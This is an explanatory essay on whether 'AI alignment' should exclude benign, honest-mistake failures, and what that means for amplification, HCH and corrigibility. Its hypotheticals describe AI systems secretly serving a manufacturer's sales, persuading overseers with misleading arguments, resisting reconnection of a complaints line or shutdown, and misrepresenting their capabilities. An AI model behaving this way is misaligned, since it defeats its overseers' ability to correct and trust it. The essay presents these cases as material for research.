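# Should the definition of AI alignment exclude benign failures? What the answer means for amplification schemes

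## Amplification, HCH and the question in dispute

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Researchers disagree about how much "aligned" should cover. Some use it broadly, for a system that does not do things its operator would judge bad or dangerous, while others use it narrowly, for a system that is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds.

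The two definitions differ on honest mistakes. Suppose a program that helps doctors recommends the wrong drug because it misread a chart. This failure is benign, meaning that it comes from ignorance, error or confusion and does not systematically favour some other goal. If the program recommends the wrong drug because its training rewarded it for a manufacturer's sales, the failure is malign, because the program is competently pursuing a goal its users never intended.

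For designers of training methods, the disagreement raises the question of whether a method's optimum, the best possible product of its training, is aligned if it still makes honest mistakes. In January 2020 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a method he called imitative amplification has an aligned optimum. When questioned, he conceded that the argument works only if benign failures do not count against alignment.

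### Loss functions and what they reward

Developers train a machine learning model by adjusting its internal numbers, step by step, to make a score called the loss as small as possible. The loss function is the rule that computes this score. For a program that labels photographs, the loss might be the share of photographs it labels wrongly. A model M\* is at the optimum of a loss function L when no other model has a lower loss, that is, when L(M\*) ≤ L(M) for every model M. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the optimum shows the direction in which training changes the model.

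A model can achieve a low loss and still not be what anyone wanted. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) names two sources of this problem. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the loss function to the programmers' intended goal. Inner alignment is the problem of matching the goal the trained model actually pursues to the loss function.

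Their example of an inner failure is a model rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The model might learn to head for doors or to head for red things, and either habit earns full reward in training. The two habits lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors.

### One round of amplification and distillation

A loss function needs a standard for scoring the model. In Go, the rules provide one, and for photographs, people can write the correct labels. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, which no single person can perform or judge well. Developers could use an easier measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model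 trained to maximise it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. They could also wait to see the results, but for transit systems the paper puts that wait at ten years per data point.

Their alternative, iterated amplification, has the model help its overseer, the person who trains it. The term "overseer" also covers a person working with AI assistants. A round begins when the overseer receives a question. She writes a sub-question, passes it to a copy of the current model and reads the reply. After several exchanges, she combines the replies into an answer to the original question. In this half of the round, called amplification, the overseer and the copies together form a stronger but slower decision-maker than the model alone.

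The other half is distillation. Developers collect many of the questions and the overseer's answers, and train the model to produce those answers directly, with no overseer and no sub-questions. The improved model is fast again, and its copies become the overseer's assistants in the next round. If M is the model and Amp(M) is the overseer working with copies of M, each round trains M to reproduce Amp(M), which makes Amp(M) better.

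At first the model replies at random, so the overseer has to answer questions without its help, and the model learns the simple answers she can give. She can then use it for the simple parts of slightly harder questions. This works even if copies of the model work together inefficiently. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies together do even 10 percent better than one alone, the model still has something to learn from.

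Amplification most closely resembles AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing itself. AlphaZero's network suggests moves, a search procedure uses those suggestions to look ahead and find better moves, and training teaches the network to match what the search found. Unlike Go, a policy question has no rules that determine whether an answer succeeds. In amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how the overseer chooses to divide questions and combine the replies, so the model has to learn her values from the same examples that teach it to be competent.

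### A question taken apart

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Suppose a town council must choose between two bus plans and asks the overseer which is better. She sends three sub-questions to copies of the model: which plan would be more useful to residents, which would cost less in total, and what could go wrong with each?

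Each sub-question divides again. To judge usefulness, someone has to forecast how many people will ride, identify the groups of passengers each plan would serve badly, and estimate how often the buses will run late. The question of cost divides into questions about construction, maintenance and the disruption from building work. For construction, one can look up what similar projects cost elsewhere.

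The answers then go back up to the overseer. Suppose they show that plan B would cost a fifth more and carry a third more passengers. The overseer has to decide whether the extra passengers are worth the money, and she recommends B. Her decision contains a value judgement, and training the model on that decision passes the judgement on to the model. Errors in the answers also reach the overseer. If the ridership forecast leaves out a new school on one of the routes, the council gets worse advice, even though everyone who worked on the question wanted to help.

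No single round of training contains both levels. When the overseer asks about total cost, the model replies at once because, in an earlier round, an overseer received that question and divided it into construction, maintenance and disruption, and developers trained the model on her conclusion. The trained model does not have to repeat those steps and may reach the same answer in a quite different way.

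All of this depends on two assumptions about people, which Christiano and Amodei stated in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the method. A person must be able to divide a task into clear smaller parts and do very small pieces of it unaided. In their example of network security, a person who cannot defend a whole network can still split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and combinations of the two, and can tell whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

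The early experiments did not test either assumption. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, using a hand-written program in place of the overseer. In one problem, the model had to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. The program split this problem in half. To find the result of 2k shuffles, it asked for the result of k shuffles, then for the result of k more from there. On all five problems, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the dividing program, depending on the problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So the method can learn from a target that keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments do not show whether people can divide real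 questions usefully.

### HCH

Suppose every round of distillation is perfect and the first model is useless. After one round, the model reproduces a person working alone. After two rounds, it reproduces a person who can consult people working alone. If each person asks two sub-questions, the model reproduces a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people after n rounds, so the team grows from one to three to seven. With ten sub-questions each and ten rounds, the team has about 1.1 billion members.

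If the rounds never stop, the result is HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Paul Christiano published the idea in January 2016 and posted it again as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). He describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. The Hugh whom the machine imitates can therefore consult another Hugh, who can consult another, and so on. Christiano offered this as his best way to make the idea of a person's "enlightened judgment" precise, though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

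Readers of the post asked how such a chain could end. If every Hugh hands his question on unchanged, nobody does any work. A commenter, Vaniver, replied that the chain ends if each Hugh answers the questions he can and passes on only parts of the others. A Hugh who cannot prove a theorem might see that three smaller results would be enough to prove it, and ask for those. The Hugh who receives the first of them may need three smaller results in turn, and the next Hugh may find his easy to prove.

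Estimates of how much such a tree could achieve are guesses. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked about a tree with ten levels in which each person has one day and ten sub-questions. paulfchristiano guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to roughly general relativity, at least if its members could pass each other references to earlier work. He added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

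*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines HCH mathematically as the fixed point of amplification, the model M for which M = Amp(M). At that point the overseer gives the same answers with the model's help as the model gives alone, so training it to imitate her would not change it. Such an equation can have more than one solution. If Hugh asks Q while answering question P, and asks P while answering Q, several pairs of answers may be equally consistent. cousin_it suggested a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. paulfchristiano accepted that HCH is uniquely defined only if chains of sub-questions end, and said that if a bad solution exists, someone has to do the work of ruling it out.

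The training data matters too, because a model with zero loss on a fixed list of questions need not be HCH. Suppose the list contains the council's question about the buses, and to answer it the overseer asks how many pupils will ride to the new school. If that sub-question is not on the list, the model can have zero loss and still give any reply to it. If the reply is wrong, the model will correctly imitate a misinformed overseer. To prevent this, developers have to add sub-questions to the training data as overseers ask them, and these lead to further sub-questions. The optimum becomes exactly HCH only in the limit, which Hubinger says requires infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. With any finite list, as with the red doors, good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour beyond it, a problem he leaves to the study of inner alignment.

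In Hubinger's analysis, imitative amplification is outer aligned if HCH is aligned, so the remaining question is whether HCH is. HCH is a tree of people, who can make mistakes such as overlooking a school.

### Two training signals, and debate

Distillation can use the overseer's work in two ways. Hubinger named the two classes of method in January 2020 and used the same names in his review that May. For a question Q, with M(Q) as the model's answer, they are:

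- Imitative amplification: make M(Q) as close as possible to the answer that a human who consults M would give.
- Approval-based amplification: make M(Q) the answer of which a human who consults M would approve most.

Under imitation, the overseer in the bus example writes her own recommendation, and training moves the model's recommendation toward hers. Under approval, the model writes the recommendation, and the overseer rates it after asking copies of the model her own questions. An approval-trained model can therefore earn a high rating with an argument she would never have thought of, including one that is merely persuasive.

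Hubinger shows that the optimum of approval-based amplification is a tree in which people alternate with models, which is not in general the same as HCH. Each model gives the answer that the human below it would most approve of, and that human is consulting an earlier model trained in the same way.

Christiano drew this distinction in his 2016 post, before the names existed. He described one version of HCH built on a program that predicts what the human would say, and another built on a program that maximises the human's evaluation. In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the model by imitation, but they expected many important applications to instead use amplification to learn a reward for the model to maximise.

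Hubinger compared both kinds of amplification with debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In debate, two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, each trying to convince a human judge that it has given the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

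## Alignment as trying to do what the operator wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018), Paul Christiano, who devised HCH, calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The alignment problem is then the problem of building powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators in this sense. Under this narrow definition, the people who forgot the new school in the bus example count as aligned, because they were trying to give good advice.

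Christiano models alignment on a human assistant who tries his hardest to do what H wants. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect of his work, or notice one without realising that H would object. He can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano still counts him as aligned, because the word describes his motives, not his knowledge or ability. Learning everything about H would make him a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

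An assistant that is aligned in this sense can still be unsafe, as the example of the unaligned successor shows. An assistant that builds a dangerous machine by accident may do as much harm as one that builds it on purpose. Christiano also doubts that the definition is meaningful for an assistant too limited to recognise H or communicate with H.

### Apples and oranges

Suppose the assistant goes to the shop to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Is the assistant trying to do what H wants?

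Philosophers distinguish two readings of such a sentence. On the *de re* reading (Latin for "about the thing"), the sentence is true if the assistant is trying to do the particular thing that H in fact wants. It is false here, because H wants oranges and the assistant is trying to buy apples. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the sentence is true if the assistant aims to do what H wants, whatever that turns out to be. The assistant has this aim, so the sentence is true. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading. If someone mentions that H wants oranges, an assistant with the *de dicto* aim will put the apples back, while one that simply wants to buy apples will still buy them.

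An aligned assistant also has to decide whether to ask H about fruit. It should weigh how much the choice matters to H, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying the question would be. An assistant that never asks because it misjudges when it may interrupt H is still aligned.

Christiano granted that a broader definition, or the *de re* reading, would be defensible. He preferred his own because the broader definition includes many problems that he considered much less urgent and thought would probably need totally different techniques. The program that recommends drugs shows why the techniques might differ. If it misread a chart, its developers can teach it to read charts better, but if it is pursuing a manufacturer's sales, that training may only help it find more patients to sell to.

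Christiano also called his definition "extremely imprecise", though he expected there to be a more exact concept behind it. One difficulty is deciding what a machine learning system is "trying" to do. Christiano argued that it is not necessarily trying to achieve whatever its training optimised, just as evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness but it would be wrong to say that humans are motivated to maximise it.

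He thought "what H wants" was even more problematic. His definition of the alignment problem includes working out what the phrase means, precisely enough to guide an AI's behaviour. In the discussion beneath the post, he added that by "want" he means an idealisation that is hard to define, not just whatever H would ask for today. Wei Dai, his most persistent critic there, replied that both "want" and "values" ordinarily mean a person's current understanding of what they want, and that readers would keep misunderstanding him unless he added an adjective.

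### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, read the definition as a proposal for dividing up the work of building an AI system that does what people want. One familiar way to divide it is to define the desired behaviour first and then find a way to produce it. The definition is usually a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and the system chooses actions that maximise the expected score. Shah called this the split between definition and optimisation. Christiano's definition suggests a split between motivation and competence, in which developers first build a system that is trying to do what people want and then make it capable enough to succeed.

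In the town council's case, definition and optimisation would mean writing a formula that scores every possible bus plan, then searching for the plan with the highest score. If the formula leaves out passengers in wheelchairs, a thorough search may well find a plan that strands them. Motivation and competence would mean finding an adviser who wants to give the council what it wants, then improving the adviser's forecasts. If the adviser forgot passengers in wheelchairs, he or she would want to be told.

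Shah claimed several advantages for the second split:

- It puts the urgent difficulty into one part. A system that is trying to help will make mistakes, but they seem much less likely to cause human extinction. He allowed for exceptions, such as the unaligned successor.
- People already manage the motivation part. Shah could imagine a person who sincerely tries to help him, but not one who could derive the optimal behaviour for his goals.
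- Small faults probably do less damage. A slightly wrong definition can lead to very bad outcomes when a powerful system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Slightly worse motivation might make little difference, though Shah noted that this depends on what "slightly worse" means.
- It leaves room for the system and its users to interact, which is awkward to describe when the definition has to come first.
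- Researchers had worked for a long time on AI systems as maximisers of expected utility, with many negative results and few positive ones.

Shah also listed drawbacks. The new split is informal and few people had worked on it, while the old one has a mathematical theory behind it. Many researchers would also argue that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like a maximiser of some utility function, which would bring the old problems back. Shah did not find that argument compelling.

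In a later review of the post, Shah added a more technical reason. Assistance games are a mathematical model in which a machine helps a person without knowing the person's reward function, the measure of what that person cares about. The machine assigns a probability to each function the person might have and learns more by interacting with them. Shah argued that a system trying to help would have reason to do much the same, because it cannot help well without finding out what the person cares about. Assistance games have to assume that the person's reward function is fixed, and he hoped that intent alignment could produce the same good behaviour without such assumptions.

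The case for excluding benign failures from the definition depends mainly on the first advantage on the list, which is a prediction that well-meant mistakes will mostly be small. If that is right, the definition loses little by leaving them out. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, disputed the prediction, arguing that a well-intentioned error could take the form of a sophisticated and catastrophic plan.

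Dai doubted that motivation and competence can be cleanly separated. Suppose engineers solve motivation by building a perfect imitation of a person who sincerely wants to help H. The imitation would be no more competent than that person, and Dai saw no general method for making it more competent. By contrast, engineers could use a correct utility function in any maximiser and transfer it to stronger ones as they built them. Shah agreed that this was a disadvantage, but he hoped to solve motivation first and leave competence for later because he thought motivation was most of the problem. Amplification is an attempt to provide the method for adding competence that Dai found missing.

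### Urgent problems filed under competence

Dai's main objection concerned priorities. He agreed that the split could be useful for breaking up a large problem, but he denied that all the urgent problems are on the motivation side. He considered it crucial to help people understand their own values better and to defend those values against manipulation by other AIs, and both problems fall on the competence side. He argued that classifying them this way would lead people to see them as less important. Even using "alignment" in Christiano's sense felt to him like accepting Christiano's ranking of the problems.

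He also described how an AI with good intentions might corrupt human values. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data or that someone has designed to fool them, and human values may be fragile in the same way. AI could give people power so quickly that their moral development falls behind. It could offer them pleasures that parts of their minds cannot resist, like far stronger versions of video games and social media. While sincerely trying to help, it could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. A system that did all this could still be aligned by Christiano's definition.

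Shah replied that it should be easy to get a well-motivated system to realise that people need help understanding their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. He was less confident about manipulation by other AIs, because a defender has to become very competent quickly, though he thought this problem was further off.

Dai accepted that the realisation would be easy but thought actually helping would be much harder. He also doubted that a system could tell which actions are irreversible before it knows what people value. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think all their resources should go into stopping the colonisation of space. To that person, a day spent on anything else is an irreversible loss. If a system is very unsure what its operator values, almost anything it does could be irreversible by some standard it has to take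 seriously. Shah's answer was to widen the system's range of tasks gradually and have cautious humans deliberate for a long time before approving anything with a large impact.

Shah expected the remedies for corrupted values to be mainly social, such as agreements to be careful with new technology. Dai asked why the same hope did not make work on motivation less urgent too, since people could also agree to delay AI until they had solved it. Shah thought it easier to set norms for something new than to interfere with a process already under way. Dai asked whether that argument would have been good when AI development was new. He also suggested technical work that researchers could do right away, such as making AI at least as useful on philosophical questions as on technical ones. A user could then ask whether some new technology was likely to corrupt them, or whether a moving argument was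 also sound.

Christiano conceded that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of some research, and that he should not have written the sentence about less urgent problems. Later in the same exchange he partly took this back. He wrote that the narrow definition does not cover every important problem but does cover a single important one, and that he preferred this to a broad category that mixes important and unimportant problems.

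He put the chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 "subjective years" above one third, and guessed that in those cases alignment failures would destroy perhaps 20 percent of the value of the future. One third of 20 percent, spread over 20 years, is about 0.3 percent a year. He guessed that work on how values change would be around ten times less cost-effective. Dai thought the two dangers were comparable, each above 20 percent if superhuman AI arrived within that time. Both men based their estimates mostly on judgement.

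Their practical advice differed less than their estimates. Dai counted about 20 researchers working full time on motivation and none on the corruption of values. He said that even if Christiano was right about the factor of ten, at least two people should be working on the corruption of values. Christiano was happy with that ratio. He added that research on dividing questions into parts, the basis of amplification, might also help with Dai's problem by making AI better at philosophical questions relative to other kinds.

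### How the word came to have two meanings

Dai also objected to Christiano's use of the word "alignment" because he believed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already used it in a wider sense. Arbital, an online reference work to which MIRI's researchers contributed, defined AI alignment as the study of how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world." It included forecasts of how quickly an AI's abilities might grow as part of the field. A reader who knew this wider sense could take Christiano's optimism about "alignment" to mean that he expected making AI turn out well overall to be easy.

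In his postscript to the 2018 post, Christiano gives a different history. He first used the term "the AI control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and reserved "alignment" for building systems that share human values. He changed his terms because some people disliked the word "control". The two words also differ slightly in meaning. One way to control an AI that wants the wrong things is to lock it in a secure box, but an aligned AI does not want the wrong things. Christiano added in the comments that he made the change in 2017, after Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested "alignment" in an email discussion.

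Christiano also argued that MIRI's usage was narrower than Arbital's definition. An early MIRI text called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he thought was nearly the same as his own definition. Dai pointed to the word "reliably" and said most people would call the assistant more reliable if it knew to bring home oranges, which is closer to the *de re* reading.

Christiano's stronger argument was that defining alignment by outcomes would make the term too broad. A system that predicts the world better will usually produce better outcomes, so work on prediction would count as alignment research, and the word would no longer separate alignment from capability in general. Dai was prepared to include predictions only where an error might lead to catastrophe. More generally, he would include problems that AI makes much worse and problems that the design of AI could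 help to solve. This rule is workable, but applying it requires a separate judgement about each problem.

Dai and Christiano could not agree on which sense should be called "alignment". Dai proposed "alignment" for the broad sense and "motivation" for the narrow one. Christiano objected that most existing uses of "alignment" would then have to change, and that the broad sense already had a name, "beneficial AI". Dai replied that "beneficial AI" for the broad sense and "alignment" for the narrow one would be the best pair if everyone would switch together. Christiano later settled on "intent alignment" for the narrow sense, and in November 2020 Hubinger named a broad counterpart "impact alignment".

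Bensinger eventually gave up hope that everyone would use "alignment" the same way. In his account, MIRI worked with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to introduce "AI alignment" as a more neutral term than "Friendly AI", which made the whole problem sound like giving a machine the right values. Russell and later Christiano had a narrower meaning in mind, and usage became inconsistent. Bensinger advised specifying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" whenever the difference matters.

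He still defended the outcome sense. He argued that researchers should focus on the results they want, and that any neat technical concept is at best a loose stand-in for those results. He also denied that "alignment" naturally refers to intentions. Two countries can be aligned for a while without caring about each other, and engineers align parts that have no goals.

The researcher arguing with Bensinger found it odd to call an AI aligned if it might crave murder and held back only because it would not get away with it. Bensinger replied that this sounded like a lot of political alliances. Neither definition of alignment, by outcome or by intent, contains the other. A well-guarded hostile system can be aligned in outcome but not in intent, and the reverse is true of a well-meaning system that makes terrible mistakes.

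### Later definitions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* combines elements of both senses. Carlsmith writes about superintelligent AI, and he counts it as a failure of alignment if humanity loses control, meaning that "rogue" AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. An AI has gone rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, manipulating its own training or deliberately misrepresenting what it can do. An AI that recommends the wrong drug by mistake has not gone rogue in this sense. Carlsmith also does not require AIs to have perfect motives, a standard he calls "complete alignment".

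The two accounts differ on Christiano's example of an unaligned successor. If a well-meaning AI builds the successor by accident and the successor takes over, the first AI was still aligned throughout in Christiano's sense. By Carlsmith's standard, humanity has failed, even though the first AI never went rogue. On Carlsmith's account, an honest mistake is therefore excusable only if it does not end in a loss of control.

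*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind report by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), separates misalignment from honest mistakes. It considers AI that at least matches the top one percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Misalignment occurs when a system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". A mistake occurs when the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm the developer did not intend. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Google DeepMind (2025) calls this category "accidents" in the blog post announcing the report.

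The line falls in roughly the same place as Christiano's, but "knowingly" is broader than it sounds. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as misaligned if it does harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could detect it with a probe, a small program trained to read the model's internal activity. A joke about death that hurts a user at a funeral is a mistake if nobody told the system about the funeral, because the cause then lies outside the system and its training.

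Leaving aside that a bag of apples does little harm, this test treats buying them as a mistake if H stopped liking apples yesterday and told nobody. If the training data wrongly taught the assistant that H likes apples, the test seems to make the purchase misaligned, because the cause lies in the training. Christiano would call the assistant aligned in both cases, provided it was trying to do what H wants.

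In one of the report's examples, a stock-trading system is rewarded during training for making money and penalized when it is caught trading on inside information. It may come to "honestly believe" that its fraud is legitimate, perhaps by forgetting what it did. Shah and colleagues class this as misalignment. Christiano thinks an aligned system can make moral errors, so before classifying the failure he would have to know whether the system was still trying to do what its operator wanted. A scheme therefore has fewer errors excused under the DeepMind test than under Christiano's.

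Shah and colleagues draw the line for reasons that closely resemble his. They group risks by the remedies they require. A misaligned AI may itself be an adversary, whereas mistakes involve no adversary, and ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, should work about as well for them as it does for human error. They think severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than severe harm from misalignment or deliberate misuse, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of the report. They make two exceptions. An AI doing original research might invent something disastrous without realising it, and military competition might lead governments to rely on AI where a single error could be catastrophic.

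They add a reason that Christiano did not give. Misalignment comes from the system and its training, so in principle developers can look for it by examining the model. To find out whether a system will make harmful mistakes, developers also have to study the setting in which people will use it, because examining the power-grid AI, for example, would not reveal the state of the transmission line.

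Shah and colleagues also warn that dividing problems into parts, as amplification does, may make mistakes worse. A system working on a deeply nested sub-question may lack information about the goals and constraints behind the original question. A system that combines the answers higher up may lack information about how they were produced and may misuse them. The report compares this to the Challenger disaster, in which upper management did not take concerns from lower down seriously enough.

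## Telling benign failures from malign ones

Christiano defined benign and malign failures in February 2018, in a discussion of the worst-case behavior of machine learning systems. A powerful system that fails catastrophically may quickly do irreversible damage, so he thought good average performance was not enough. Such a system should also never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or on the rare occasions when it goes wrong.

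In a benign failure, a system performs poorly in a situation it cannot handle. It may behave erratically or end up serving an outside attacker. Christiano compared these failures to weaknesses in physical or computer security. They create openings for destructive conflict but do not systematically work against human values. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. Such failures systematically favour whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they fail.

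Suppose thousands of clinics use the program that recommends drugs. If it misreads charts, its errors will scatter across many drugs, and some will do no harm. But if the program is trying to increase one manufacturer's sales, its errors will all move patients toward that manufacturer's drugs, and a more capable program will move more patients.

A benign failure can threaten humanity's survival or long-term future when the stakes are already high, just as human incompetence can. A malign failure can do so without any other dangerous technology or situation, because a capable system with the wrong goal can create the danger itself.

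### Why malign failures might be avoidable

Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He considered malign failures less likely and hoped developers could avoid them even in the worst case.

Adversarial training is one way to look for failures of either kind. An adversary, which may be another AI model, searches for inputs that make the system fail, and developers train the system on what it finds. However hard the adversary searches, it will probably miss some failures. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. At that rate, the 20th failure takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years, while situations that the adversary never tried will keep arising.

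He hoped to detect malign failures mainly through transparency, the study of what happens inside a model. A model becomes intelligent only through training, which improves only the parts that do something during training. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it has to use parts that were active in training but behave differently under other conditions. Developers could therefore look for it by observing the model's internals as it processes ordinary training data. A benign failure offers no such clue, because a model that never learned to read a certain kind of chart has no special machinery for misreading it.

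Christiano illustrated this with aliens who train humans to solve mathematical problems. If the aliens can only observe behaviour, they may conclude that the humans will always solve the problems they are given. If they could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

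Shah at first thought this argument assumed models cannot behave intelligently outside their training data. Christiano replied that it assumed only that the intelligent parts of a model must have done something useful in training. Shah still doubted that anyone could guarantee that transparency would reveal every failure in a form people can understand. Christiano had a related worry that developers who repeatedly train away the failures they understand may be left with the ones they do not. He also thought understanding a model probably requires an overseer much smarter than the model. Such an overseer was one of the things he hoped amplification would provide.

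Part of the case for the narrow definition is therefore practical, because no system can avoid every honest mistake, but one might be able to avoid all malign failures. This argument depends on being able to tell the two apart, and Christiano himself described a case where that is difficult.

### A slight error and a thorough search

Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. Christiano pointed out that if the prediction is even slightly wrong, though the error is an honest one, the system has an incentive to apply its intelligence to a purpose at odds with what the person really wants.

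Whether this happens depends on what "slightly wrong" means. An error that is small for every strategy does little harm, however thorough the search. Let U(s) be the true value of a strategy s to the person, and let Û(s) be the value the system predicts. The system chooses the strategy with the highest Û. If Û is within ε of U for every strategy, the chosen strategy is at most 2ε worse than the best one. At worst, the system underrates the best strategy by ε and overrates the chosen one by ε.

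The danger comes from a prediction that is accurate for ordinary strategies but badly wrong for a few strange ones. If it greatly overrates one of a million strategies, a person who considers ten at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding that strategy. A system that compares all one million will choose it because the error ranks it first.

The town council could run into this problem with its buses. Suppose its system has learned from past surveys that residents are happier when they complain less. This holds for ordinary bus plans because better services attract fewer complaints. But of all possible strategies, the one that leads to the fewest complaints may be disconnecting the complaints line. If the council tries to reconnect the line, the system will predict more complaints and therefore unhappier residents, so it has a reason to resist.

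The case satisfies both of Christiano's definitions. The system lacks information about what residents want, which suggests a benign failure, but it also competently pursues a goal nobody intended, which makes the failure malign. Christiano wrote that in a system built this way, incompetence does systematically disfavour human values.

The researcher Anca Dragan draws a similar distinction in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). In an accident, an AI with power over important decisions unintentionally causes a bad outcome. She contrasts accidents with "optimized misalignment", the subject of the talk, which she says she came to through work on robots that infer people's goals by observing them. By this distinction, a failure that begins with a wrong model of a person is not an accident if the system then optimises for the goals given by that model.

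### Corrigible rather than optimal

Christiano's remedy was to aim for corrigible rather than optimal behaviour. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls a system corrigible if it helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises and remain in control of their resources. Other researchers often use the word more narrowly, for a system that lets people switch it off.

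The system Christiano has in mind acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, including those about the system itself. When she presses the off button, it turns off because that is what she prefers. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Christiano regards his design as an exception because the overseer has preferences about whether the system protects itself.

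For each action it considers, a corrigible version of the council's system would predict how happy the overseer would be with it. It could reject the plan to disconnect the complaints line just by predicting that the overseer would object, without knowing how residents weigh cost against frequent service. Christiano argues that such predictions are easy. Even a rough model of a person is enough to tell that she wants a machine to stop when she presses the button and does not want it to lie to her.

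Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI suggested that judgements like these seem easy only from a human point of view. Christiano disagrees. He thinks it is objectively easier to recognise that a plan would mislead someone than to invent such a plan. He also expects these predictions to improve as systems become more capable, so developers should see well in advance whether the predictions are good enough.

Corrigibility should also keep small errors from growing. A system with a distorted copy of the overseer's values will try to pass the distortion on to its successors, while a corrigible system will try to give them the overseer's actual values. Even a rough idea of her preferences is enough to tell that she would want that idea improved. Christiano describes this as a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that if developers start close enough, the system will help them correct the remaining errors.

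If he is right, the line between the two kinds of failure becomes clearer again. The council's system can be wrong about buses in many ways and still stop when someone tells it to, so those failures are benign. Only an error that makes the system resist correction is malign.

The remedy depends on why the system accepts correction. Christiano warns that if it shares the overseer's long-term values and defers to her only to promote them, a slight divergence in values will turn the two into adversaries. He thinks the same could happen in an assistance game if the system infers values slightly different from those she would reach on reflection. To avoid this, the system has to act on her present wish to stay in control, whatever it has concluded about her deeper values.

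A search can also exploit errors in the prediction of approval, because the system still compares actions by a predicted score and, among enough actions, may find one that it wrongly expects the overseer to like. Christiano's argument works best when the system considers an action because it would manipulate her, since the system can then easily foresee her objection. The argument is weaker for an action that misleads her by accident, such as the sincere but mistaken moral argument that Dai worried about. Christiano also restricts most of his argument to situations like those in training.

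Finally, a system that learns to be corrigible may stop being corrigible when conditions change. Yudkowsky feared that an AI that seemed corrigible while it was less intelligent than people might suddenly behave in extreme ways once it became more intelligent and reconsidered the principle of corrigibility. Christiano expected corrigibility to influence how the system reasons, rather than be a principle the system would reconsider. But he conceded that if corrigible reasoning has to be learned, it does not adequately protect against failures of learning. In 2018 he called the hope of sharpening the distinction between benign and malign failures in this way "highly speculative".

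A commenter on *Corrigibility* suggested a safeguard for systems that search for the best outcome. Such a system could score each outcome near the bottom of its plausible range, and lower the scores further as it compares more outcomes. This would push many overrated strategies down the list, but not those that the system overrates with high confidence.

### Kosoy's preference learner

Vanessa Kosoy described an error of that kind in the comments on Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. It requires assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what those people want. If the assumptions are inadequate, the system may infer an entirely wrong reward function. Kosoy asked whether such a system would still be aligned, since it is trying to do what the user wants and is merely wrong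 about what that is.

Suppose the system assumes that people always choose what is best for them, and it sees H, who is trying to give up crisps, eating them late at night. It concludes that H wants crisps, so it buys more. When H throws them away, the system assumes that this was also the best choice for H, and may conclude that H wants a fresh packet.

The system's belief may not change, however much evidence it gets. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e is P(h | e) = P(e | h)P(h) / P(e). If the system starts with P(h) = 0 for the hypothesis that H sometimes acts against H's own wishes, then P(h | e) is zero whatever H does next.

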